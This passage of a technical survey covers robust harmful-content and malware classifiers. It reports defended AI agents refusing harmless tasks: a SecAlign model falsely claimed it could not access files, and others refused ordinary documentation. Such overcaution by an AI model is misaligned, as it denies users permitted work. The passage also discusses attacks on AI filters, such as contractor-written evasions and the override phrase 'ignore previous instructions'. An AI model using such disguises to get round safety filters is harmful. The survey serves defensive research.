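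$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N_{\text{harmful}}} \sum_{x \text{ harmful}} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-J_\theta(x)}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on all $N$ unaltered examples. In the second, $J_\theta(x)$ is a guaranteed lower limit on the harmful label's lead over the harmless one after any alteration within the budget. Zhang and Evans compute it with a method by Wong and Kolter. If $J_\theta(x)$ is above zero, the input has a certificate. The smallest lead an attacker can actually cause is never below this limit, so the second term may overstate the worst-case loss but cannot understate it. $\alpha$ balances ordinary accuracy against robustness.

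The experiments used images rather than harmful and harmless text. On handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. A network trained to resist all changes equally left 22.3 per cent of eights without a certificate. Training that protected only the digit 8 lowered that share to 5.8 per cent, with almost no change in ordinary error. Protecting all five odd digits lowered the share without a certificate from 14.5 to 10.0 per cent. The odd-digit result is the better guide to what a filter would gain, because mistakes on odd digits make up half of all possible mistakes, just as misses are one of a filter's two possible mistakes.

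Part of the gain may come from the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs, which the cost-sensitive objective includes. Zhang and Evans trained the comparison network on the worst-case loss alone.

They also tested whether weighting the errors in ordinary training would be enough. To model a forger altering a cheque, they set the cost of mistaking a digit for a larger one to the square of the difference, and the cost of mistaking it for a smaller one to 0.1. The cost under attack is the total cost of all the mistakes that the certificate cannot rule out for a digit, averaged over digits.

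| Training | Ordinary error rate | Cost of ordinary mistakes | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Ordinary, with costs | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust, all changes equal | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Robust, with costs | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Adding costs to ordinary training cut the cost of mistakes without an attack by 70 per cent but left the cost under attack unchanged at 85.197. That is the highest possible cost on these test digits, so neither ordinary network had a certificate against any costly mistake on any digit. Some attacks might still fail, because Wong and Kolter's limit can be very loose for networks that were not trained with it.

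Robust training without error weights raised the weighted error on unaltered inputs almost fivefold, from 0.054 to 0.252. Adding the weights brought it back to 0.060 and more than halved the weighted error under attack, which fits the argument about capacity. A team that only increases the weight on misses should therefore expect fewer misses on unaltered inputs, but no protection against disguised ones. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method works only for toy models and simple limits on the attacker.

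### Redwood's injury filter

Nobody has a comparable formula for all the ways of rewording a text, so developers of text filters train on attacks that people or programs have found. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried to reach very high reliability this way on a deliberately simple task. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for a program that reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. The filter rejects the proposal if it introduces an injury, and the program tries again until the filter accepts one.

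They set the threshold as low as they could without human raters clearly preferring the unfiltered stories. The threshold was about 0.2 per cent, so the filter rejected any sentence it gave at least a 1 in 500 chance of describing an injury. On 100,033 ordinary sentences, of which 2,447 described injuries, each version of the filter missed only two or three injuries. The false-alarm rate was between 24 and 28 per cent, and only about 9 per cent of the flagged sentences described injuries. A story program can tolerate this because it can try again after a false alarm, but a filter that blocked a quarter of people's harmless requests would be useless.

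This reliability came from the threshold, since the version without any adversarial training also missed only two injuries. To find out what adversarial training added, Ziegler and colleagues collected three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these into 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote sentences with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score, which gave 4,904 examples.

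They then trained four filters, each time adding examples of one more kind of attack and removing an equal number of ordinary examples. Contractors attacked all four with the rewriting tool, without knowing which filter they faced. Each successful attack took about twice as long against the fully trained filter as against the one without adversarial training. The fully trained filter also resisted attacks designed for the earlier versions, while attacks designed for the fully trained filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so training had removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

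Ziegler and colleagues call the gain significant but the work exploratory, because they eventually want a filter for which nobody can find a failure. Doubling the time needed to find one falls far short of that. In an informal test, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the rewriting tool but only one in three and a half hours without it. One person's results cannot establish a tenfold speed-up, but even a twofold speed-up would cancel the gain from training. However, the time needed to find a clear-cut failure may have more than doubled, because contractors tended to submit more ambiguous examples against the stronger versions of the filter.

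Adversarial training did not raise the false-alarm rate, which was 25.5 per cent without it and 24.5 per cent after training on all three attacks. This may be because about two thirds of the attack examples were labelled harmless, since many of the contractors' attempts and GPT-3's paraphrases did not describe an injury. The filter was therefore trained on about 12,500 harmless sentences that came from the same process as the successful attacks. Ziegler and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they measured false alarms only on ordinary story sentences.

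### Which attacks to train on

Malware detection suits one-sided training because malware authors alter their own programs but not other people's. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained detectors for Android apps against several attacks. Two of these produced working malicious apps: PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses none. Others, such as JSMA, directly changed the features given to the detector, without checking that a working app could have them.

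A neural network trained against the PK-Greedy attack reached a robust accuracy (the share of malware it still catches after an attack) of 63.6 per cent against PK-Greedy, but only 0.3 per cent against EvadeDroid. The same network trained against JSMA, a less realistic attack, reached 59.3 per cent against PK-Greedy and 48.4 per cent against EvadeDroid. A defender who tested only against PK-Greedy would have chosen it for training and had almost no protection against EvadeDroid.

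Adversarial training against unrealistic attacks can harm simpler detectors. On one set of features, a linear detector had an F1 score of 71 per cent before adversarial training. Training against PK-Greedy left this almost unchanged, while training against JSMA reduced it to 55 per cent. The neural network lost less than two points in either case. Bostani and colleagues suggest that training against impossible attacks makes a detector defend regions where no real malware can be, which makes it less accurate on ordinary apps. In the notation of the one-sided objective, $B(x)$ is then too large. The F1 scores do not measure how much of the loss came from false alarms.

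Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, recommend training on every change an attacker can actually make and on no others. They worked on the part of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did in a test environment, such as which files it opened. An automated attacker learned to alter these reports, but only in ways that would leave the malware working. It could add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, but could not remove any.

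After a few rounds of attack and retraining, the attacker's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to about 0. Editing the reports directly kept a full training session to about 45 hours, whereas running every altered program would have taken about seven years on the same equipment.

The result of zero applies to the listed changes and to an attacker as skilled as the trained one. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a fresh attacker for the final test, which is stricter than replaying old attacks, but a better attacker might still succeed. Their malware also came from only three families.

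The two studies' findings are more consistent than their advice suggests. PK-Greedy is a realistic attack, but it uses only some of the changes a malware author can make, and EvadeDroid used others. The attack used in training needs to cover all the changes an attacker can make, and realism helps mainly by avoiding unnecessary loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. A team can list those changes for reports with 13 kinds of entry, but users of a language model can invent new disguises at any time, so training on known attacks gives weaker protection there.

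### How a filter learns to flag the disguise

Many attacks leave traces, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions", encoded text or a request placed inside a story. If these traces appear mostly in the harmful training examples, a classifier can reduce its training loss by flagging them, whatever the text asks for. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut and the resulting false alarms over-defence.

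A naive Bayes filter, the kind Dalvi and colleagues used for spam, shows how this works. Suppose "ignore" appears in 300 of 1,000 attacks in the training data but only 3 of 1,000 harmless messages. The word is 100 times as common in attacks, so it adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to a message's score. Suppose also that the filter flags scores above zero and that the rest of a harmless message contributes −10. One or two such words leave the score below zero, but three raise it to 3.8, and the filter flags the message. Neural networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, but they can learn the same association.

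If the inner search found the worst alteration, the attacker would stop using "ignore" as soon as the filter relied on it, and the shortcut would no longer catch attacks. A fixed collection of attacks cannot adapt this way. But even a perfect search would not fully protect harmless users, because if no harmless training example contained "ignore", training would not penalize the filter for flagging every message with that word.

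### Measuring over-defence

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test for this problem in filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a language model's input. Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and of ordinary prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked them. The test has 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.

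The results below also include harmless prompts and attacks from other test sets. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 are general models that Li and Liu asked to look for prompt injection, and the others are specialized filters.

| Filter | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless prompts | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 8.5% |
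| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |

The three filters that missed the fewest attacks flagged almost all of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. Ranking filters only by missed attacks would put PromptGuard first, even though it let through only 3 of those sentences. Using NotInject alone is just as misleading, because it contains no attacks and a filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 came close to a perfect score on NotInject but missed 72 per cent of attacks.

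Newer results show how the problem grows with the number of trigger words. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight guard models, which look for harmful content in general:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
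| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers 113 sentences, so 0.9 per cent is one false alarm and only Granite's increase is large. The pattern still matches the naive Bayes example, where several weak signals together push a harmless message over the threshold.

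These rates are far below those of the specialized filters, but general guard models can still rely on shortcuts. The same study tested them on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23 per cent of the prompts, and the largest Qwen3Guard flagged 20 per cent. A guard trained on violent requests can wrongly flag prompts containing "kill" while treating "ignore" as an ordinary word. A useful test of over-defence therefore has to use harmless prompts that share features with the attacks that the filter was trained on.

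### False alarms in agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and a refusal at any step can stop the whole task. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) used 97 harmless office, banking, travel and messaging tasks to test agents built on language models trained to resist prompt injection. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are three versions of this training. They build the defence into the model instead of a separate filter, but the training is similar to a filter's because it pairs harmless examples with attacks.

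| Model | Defence | Failed at the first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

The first-step failures came before the agent had read any outside text, so retrieved documents could not have caused them. In one case, a model with SecAlign refused to look for a quarterly report, saying it could not access files, although it had a tool for doing so. Li and Zhao also tested Llama 3 on 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". It refused none without a defence, 15 with SecAlign and 43 with StruQ.

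Li and Zhao attribute all of these failures to shortcuts. That explanation fits SecAlign's refusals better than StruQ's first-step failures. Most of StruQ's were malformed commands, so it may instead have damaged the model's ability to write commands in the required format. The damage did not always last, since Llama 3 with StruQ recovered from most of its early failures and completed 80 per cent of the tasks.

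Their finding that the defences also made the models less secure is harder to interpret, because they counted an attack as stopped only if the model refused. A model that ignored a planted instruction and carried on with its task would also be safe.

Meta SecAlign caused almost none of this damage, so training against attacks doesn't have to make an agent unusable. Meta SecAlign differs from SecAlign in more than one way, including its base model and a separate channel for outside text, and the experiment does not show which difference explains the result.

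A separate filter can cause similar trouble if it checks every step. Li and Zhao note that the reported false-alarm rates of such defences are typically below 5 per cent on single prompts. A filter with a 5 per cent rate would interrupt about 40 per cent of harmless ten-step tasks if it checked each step and its errors were independent.

### Harmless examples with the same features

The remedy is to train the classifier on harmless examples that contain the same surface features as the attacks. In the naive Bayes example, suppose the defender adds 300 harmless messages containing "ignore". The word then appears in 30 per cent of attacks and 23 per cent of harmless messages, and its contribution to the score falls from 4.6 to about 0.25. Three such words would together add less than 1, so the score would depend mainly on the rest of the message.

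Li and Liu automated this for their own filter, InjecGuard. They first trained it on 20 public data sets, then gave it every entry in its vocabulary as a separate input. A single word cannot be an attack, so if the filter flagged one, it was relying on a shortcut. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless examples containing random combinations of the flagged words, and retrained the filter from scratch with these examples included.

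They had earlier added 435 attacks in 17 formats, such as emails, tables and web pages, because the public data contained few attacks of those kinds. The table shows the effect of each addition:

| Training data | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless prompts | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| Plus 435 attacks in new formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 24.1% |
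| Plus 1,000 harmless examples with flagged words | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

The 435 attacks made up less than 3 per cent of the attack examples, yet they raised the false alarm rate on NotInject by 11 percentage points. The rate fell on other harmless prompts, so a team without a test like NotInject would have seen only improvements. The 1,000 harmless examples more than reversed the increase on NotInject without increasing the number of missed attacks.

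Li and Liu had to retrain the filter from scratch. When they instead added the harmless examples by continuing to train the existing filter, it still flagged 31.9 per cent of NotInject. A general technique for discouraging shortcuts reduced false alarms on NotInject to 13.3 per cent, but the filter then missed 34.5 per cent of attacks. That technique reduces reliance on suspicious words without showing the filter harmless uses of them, which may be why the filter also missed real attacks.

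The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit, because the same language model wrote both the training examples and the test sentences, using the same recipe of one to three trigger words per sentence. The fall in the false alarm rate from 18.6 to 14.3 per cent on other harmless prompts is better evidence, because those prompts came from elsewhere. Even at the lower rate, the classifier would produce more than 1,400 false alarms a day on a service that receives 10,000 harmless messages daily.

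Adding matched examples only widens the sample of harmless inputs to include more of what honest users write, whereas symmetric training searches for the worst alteration of every harmless input, including alterations that no honest user would make. *DARWIN* disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, which serves the same purpose as matched examples, but for formats instead of single words. Both methods make attack-like harmless inputs far more common in the training data than in real traffic, so the defender should still set the threshold on a sample of real traffic.

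Lek and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts by changing what the classifier learns. Most guard models read a text and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", so a few telling words can be enough to settle the answer. Their own LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the whole text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, then compares the two:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

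This score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, with learned estimates in place of the true probabilities. Every word contributes to it, so the harmless parts of a text count as well as the alarming ones. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on NotInject but flagged 12 per cent of the harmless prompts in PHTest, so training still needs harmless examples chosen to resemble attacks.

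### Stress tests for harmless inputs

A filter can meet an overall cap on false alarms and still fail users whose harmless prompts look like attacks. Suppose 2 per cent of harmless messages contain attack-like wording, and a filter flags 40 per cent of those and 0.2 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 harmless messages, it raises about 100 false alarms, an overall rate of just under 1 per cent, but 80 of them fall on the 200 messages with attack-like wording. The people who write such messages may be security staff, programmers or novelists, and would find the filter almost unusable.

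The classifier therefore still needs a stress test on harmless inputs, even if no outsider is trying to cause false alarms. The test needs real or realistic harmless inputs that share features with attacks, and a separate limit on the false-alarm rate for these inputs. The defender doesn't need to search for the worst alteration of each input.

A filter with no false alarms on NotInject's 339 sentences could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.9 per cent on sentences of that kind, at 95 per cent confidence. A larger group would lower that bound. Some of the features should also be absent from the training data, or the test will only measure how well the filter has memorized which words are harmless. Because 435 new attacks were enough to change InjecGuard's behaviour, the defender should repeat the test whenever new attacks are added to the training data.

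## Can a classifier be built so that certain disguises provably fail?

Adversarial training makes known attacks less likely to succeed, but it rarely rules out a new disguise. Some classifiers compute their scores in a way that rules out a whole kind of disguise. Monotone classifiers withstand disguises that only add content, however much the attacker adds. Feature-convex networks withstand any change smaller than a limit that the defender can calculate for each input. Neither design protects harmless inputs against tampering, which the directional requirement allows.

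### Monotone classifiers

Adding innocent content is often the easiest disguise. Spammers append ordinary words to an advertisement, and malware authors attach unused code from harmless programs. Removing content is riskier for them because the malware may stop working. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine of ten published attacks on PDF malware detectors only added content.

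Suppose a classifier sees an input as a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $x_i$ is 1 if the input has feature $i$ and 0 if it does not. A score $s$ is monotone if adding features never lowers it:

$$x_i \le x'_i \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s(x) \le s(x')$$

A monotone classifier that flags a harmful input therefore also flags every version of it with extra features. The simplest monotone score is a weighted sum without negative weights:

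$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

The constant $b$ must be negative, or a classifier that flags scores above zero would flag almost everything. The training program keeps the weights non-negative by setting any negative weight to zero after each step. A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease.

Here is an invented example with three features:

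| | Ordinary weights | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reads saved passwords | 3 | 3 |
| Sends data to an unknown server | 2 | 2 |
| Has a help menu | −4 | 0 |
| Constant $b$ | −2 | −4 |

A password thief with the first two features scores 3 with the ordinary weights and 1 with the non-negative ones, so both classifiers flag it. If its author adds a help menu, the ordinary score falls to −1 and that classifier no longer flags it, but the non-negative score stays at 1, so the other classifier still does.

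Non-negative weights can cause false positives. A harmless password manager with all three features scores −1 under the ordinary classifier, which passes it, but 1 under the non-negative classifier, which flags it. Lowering $b$ to −6 would let both the manager and the thief through. Other non-negative weights would not help. The manager has every feature of the thief and one more, so any monotone classifier must give it at least as high a score and cannot flag the thief without also flagging the manager. Innocent features can still influence $b$ during training, but they can no longer count as evidence that a particular program is harmless.

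### The price on real malware and spam

Fleshman and colleagues tested non-negative weights on two malware detectors and two collections of email. One detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and the other looked for short byte sequences. The attacker knew each model completely but could only add content.

| Filter | Evaded, ordinary | Evaded, non-negative | Missed without attack, ordinary | Missed without attack, non-negative |
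|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| Spam, 2006 | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 18.0% |
| Spam, 2007 | 100% | 0% | 0.1% | 6.0% |

Adding 41 byte sequences got every malicious file past the ordinary byte-sequence detector. Adding seven words in 2006, or four in 2007, got every spam message past the ordinary spam filter.

The 0.6 per cent for MalConv came from padding, which the guarantee did not cover. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special padding value. The malware in the training data was shorter on average than the harmless files, so the network learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending content, even random bytes, lowered the score because it replaced some of the padding and so removed that evidence from the network's input. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding's internal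 representation at zero so that it cannot affect the score.

They accept the loss of accuracy because it consists mainly of extra misses, which antivirus companies tend to prefer to false alarms. This fits the malware results, where the reported precision implies little change in false alarms, but not the spam results. On the 2007 emails, precision fell from 99.9 to 96.2 per cent. If the test emails had the same proportion of spam as the whole collection, the false-alarm rate rose from under 1 per cent to about 7 per cent, which few people would accept from a spam filter.

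Fleshman and colleagues also suggest using the ordinary model by default and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack, but an attacker could try to avoid those signs. A defender could instead flag a file if either model flags it. Any malware the non-negative model catches would then still be caught after padding, and the ordinary model would still catch undisguised malware that the non-negative one misses. This combination would raise more false alarms than either model alone, so both models would need stricter thresholds for flagging a file.

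### Attackers who remove or move content

A monotone score can fall when an attacker removes something. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this matters. A PDF has a tree structure, with branches for its pages, its metadata and any scripts it runs. The classifiers in the study used 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the tree.

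They compared an ordinary neural network with monotone classifiers built from decision trees, and with networks trained on proved limits. As in Zhang and Evans's method, this training penalizes the worst score that a malicious file could get after a permitted change, using a proved limit instead of a search for attacks. The last three columns give the share of malicious test files for which no permitted change could make the classifier pass the file:

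| Classifier | False-alarm rate | Any insertions | Deletions in one branch | Deletions in two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Network trained on insertions or deletions in one branch | 0.56% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| The same, also trained on any insertions | 1.89% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% |

The monotone classifier had the best guarantee against insertions and the worst against deletions. It also raised about 25 times as many false alarms as the ordinary network, or 178 instead of 7 per 10,000 harmless documents.

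The deletion figures exaggerate the classifier's weakness, because deleting a branch may remove the malicious code, and a classifier should pass a file that is no longer malicious. In one test, an optimization program got every malicious file past the monotone classifiers by changing at most 15 features. When Chen and colleagues built real PDFs with these changes, none still worked as malware.

They then designed an attack that moves the malicious code to another place in the document where it will still run, and deletes other content. They ran each altered file in an isolated test system to check that it was still malicious. This attack got every file past the 100-tree monotone classifier with at most ten feature changes. The network trained on changes in one branch also eventually failed, but the attack needed at least 159 changes to get any file past it. The network trained on all three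 kinds of change still caught 44 per cent of the files after a three-week attack.

Monotone classifiers did better when the attacker started from a harmless document and inserted malicious code. The 100-tree version caught 49 per cent of 250 such files, while the ordinary network and the one trained on changes in one branch caught none. The harmless content around the malicious code could not lower the monotone score, so detection depended only on how suspicious the inserted code was.

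Evidence from larger collections suggests that monotonicity can reduce accuracy much more than it did in this PDF test. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier monotone detector that Incer and colleagues built for a collection of more than 1.1 million programs. Monotonicity cut its detection rate on newer programs by 13 per cent, to 62 per cent.

### Features that attackers can only increase

Non-negative weights don't help if attackers can lower the feature values. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a feature that measures what share of a program's readable text is a certain character. Attackers may find it hard to remove that character, but they can lower its share by adding other text. Adding text would not lower a count of the character.

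Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust if its classifier is monotone and none of the attacker's permitted changes can lower a feature. They also prove, conversely, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a step that processes the features, followed by a monotone classifier. In a simplified version of the converse argument, let $d(P)$ be 1 if a robust detector flags program $P$ and 0 if it passes it. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0. So $d$ is itself a feature that attackers cannot lower, and the rule "flag if $d$ is 1" is monotone.

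Monotonicity therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the defender has the right features. The argument is little help in finding them, because it starts from a detector that is already robust.

#### Learning the features from attacks

ERDALT, a method from the same paper, is designed to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose malware authors can replace one Windows command, CreateFile, with a near-equivalent, CreateFileEx. This lowers the first command's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1. The attacker can lower either count, but not their sum.

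ERDALT looks for such combinations with a linear layer $L$, which turns the original features into weighted sums. Let $\delta$ be the change that one alteration makes to the features. Training pushes $L(\delta)$ to be non-negative for every change in the examples. If an attacker combines several alterations, the total effect on the processed features is

$$L(x') - L(x) = \sum_i L(\delta_i) \ge 0$$

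The processed features can only stay the same or rise, and a monotone network then scores them. This would be a guarantee if the defender knew every $\delta$ and each alteration had the same effect on every program. ERDALT learns from 1,033 attack examples, so it has no guarantee against new alterations.

Gimenez and colleagues tested each detector with eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious program a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

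| Detector | Ranking accuracy | Malware that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network without the linear layer | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer without a monotone network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest on selected features | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotone network without the linear layer was easier to evade than the ordinary network, so monotonicity can make evasion easier when attackers can lower the features. ERDALT fixed most of that problem, but a simpler method did better on both measures. It discarded every feature that the example attacks had lowered, then trained a random forest, an ordinary classifier made of many decision trees. The forest has no guarantee either, because it can still treat added content as evidence of harmlessness. None of the 200 attempts to evade it succeeded, but its true evasion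 rate against these eight attacks could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

### Keeping only the strongest evidence

Most monotone detectors apply the same restriction to every layer, which limits what they can learn. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows how to restrict only the last step. Its detector for Android apps, MalSets, treats an app as a set $S$ of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contacts. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which a set counts as harmful if at least one of its members is harmful.

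A neural network reads each string separately and gives it 200 values. For each of these, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any string in the app received. If $\phi_j(s)$ is the $j$-th value for string $s$, the score is

$$f(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Adding strings cannot lower a maximum, and because no $w_j$ is negative, it cannot lower the score either. An ordinary network in effect sums the contributions of all the strings, so enough innocent ones can outweigh a malicious one.

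Only the final weights $w_j$ have to be non-negative. The network that processes the strings needs no restriction, because adding a string does not change the values of the others. Restricting only the last layer of a conventional network is not enough, because added features can lower the values that reach that layer. When Herzog and colleagues tried this, the strongest attack still got all the previously detected malware past the classifier.

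MalSets can also process strings that did not exist when it was trained, because a general-purpose text model first converts each string into numbers. Most other detectors ignore any string outside a fixed list, but 85 per cent of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

#### Results with and without an attacker

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google's app store. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on 30 months of later apps, about a tenth of which were malware. Each month the detector learned from 400 newly labelled apps. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, and the strongest attacker knew the whole model.

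The table gives F1 scores with and without an attack. The last column gives the scores when the strongest attacker disguised all malware from January 2022 onwards and the detectors could learn from the disguised apps labelled each month.

| Detector | F1 without attack | Detected malware that the strongest attack got through | F1 with all malware disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, an ordinary network | 37.5% | 100% | 17.4% |
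| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% |
| MalSets design without the restriction on final weights | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |
| MonoGBT, an earlier monotone detector | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |
| DeepDrebin with non-negative weights | 13.1% | 0% | 13.1% |

None of the five attacks got a detected app past MalSets, and its F1 score without an attack was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. This is the strongest evidence so far that a monotone detector can be competitive. MalSets still scored 9.7 points lower than the same design without the monotonicity restriction.

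Whether MalSets is worth its lower F1 on undisguised malware depends on how much malware attackers disguise. Even when all of it was disguised, the unrestricted version scored only 1.7 points below MalSets, because it learned from the disguised apps each month. In a harsher test, attackers kept adding code until an app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling, and the unrestricted version's F1 fell to 30.3 per cent. If F1 falls in proportion to the share of malware that is disguised, MalSets does better once that share exceeds about 85 per cent in the first test or 55 per cent in the harsher one. A team that cannot retrain every month has a much stronger reason to choose MalSets.

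Richer features reduce the password manager problem, but they do not eliminate the loss in performance. With a fixed list of 10,000 strings, 32 per cent of the malware had only features that a harmless app could also contain, so no monotone detector could separate the two. That share fell to 14 per cent with 100,000 strings and to 3 per cent with all strings. The F1 score was almost the same with 100,000 strings as with all strings, however, so other causes must account for much of the remaining loss.

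Herzog and colleagues leave open what happens when attackers remove malicious features without breaking the malware. A monotone filter is also badly suited to settings where outsiders can tamper with harmless inputs, because anything they add can only raise the score, and the user cannot lower it again by adding innocent content. Long harmless inputs are more likely to cause false alarms, because each extra part could trigger one that the rest of the input cannot offset.

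### Feature-convex networks

A defender who expects attackers to change existing content needs a different guarantee. Pfrommer and colleagues get one from convex functions, whose graphs are straight or curve upwards like a bowl. A convex function never goes below any of its tangents, so if a classifier's score is convex, the score and its slope at one input give a lower limit on the score at every other input.

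Their classifier transforms the input with a simple feature map $\varphi$, then scores the result with a convex neural network $g$. It flags the input if $g(\varphi(x))$ is above zero. For $g$ to be convex, the weights between its layers must be non-negative, but weights that act directly on the features can be negative. A feature can therefore count as evidence of harmlessness, which is impossible in a monotone classifier.

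#### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose that an attacker changes a flagged input $x$ by $\delta$. Let $\nabla g$ be the gradient of $g$ at $\varphi(x)$, which gives its slope in each direction. Because $g$ lies above its tangent,

$$g(\varphi(x+\delta)) \ge g(\varphi(x)) + \nabla g \cdot \big(\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)\big)$$

The last term is most negative when the features move directly against the gradient. It can then lower the score by at most the size of the gradient times the distance that the features move. The feature map must also have a known Lipschitz constant, $\text{Lip}(\varphi)$, which is the most that the features can move per unit of change in the input. Together these give

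$$g(\varphi(x+\delta)) \ge g(\varphi(x)) - \|\nabla g\|_* \,\text{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\delta\|$$

The right-hand side stays above zero, so the classifier still flags the input, as long as

$$\|\delta\| < r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\text{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\nabla g\|_*}$$

The certified radius $r(x)$ is large when the score is high and the slope is gentle. The star means that the way to measure the gradient depends on how the defender measures the attacker's change:

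| Size of the attacker's change | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all features ($\ell_1$) | Its largest entry |
| Straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) | Its ordinary length |
| Largest change to any one feature ($\ell_\infty$) | The sum of its entries, ignoring signs |

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements of a file, both near zero for harmless files, and flags the file when $g(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 4$ is positive, which means the point lies outside a circle of radius 2. There is no feature map, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. A malicious file at $(3, 4)$ has a score of $9 + 16 - 4 = 21$ and a gradient of $(6, 8)$, whose length is 10. Its certified radius in straight-line distance is therefore $21/10 = 2.1$. The true distance to the circle is 3, so the certificate is correct but conservative.

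#### Why only one class gets a certificate

To certify a harmless input, the defender would need an upper limit on its score after any change. The tangent gives only a lower limit, and a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent. In the example, a harmless file at $(0, 1)$ has a score of −3 and a gradient of length 2. The same formula, applied to the size of the score, would give a radius of 1.5. But the file is only 1 away from the circle, so a change of 1.2 could make the classifier flag it.

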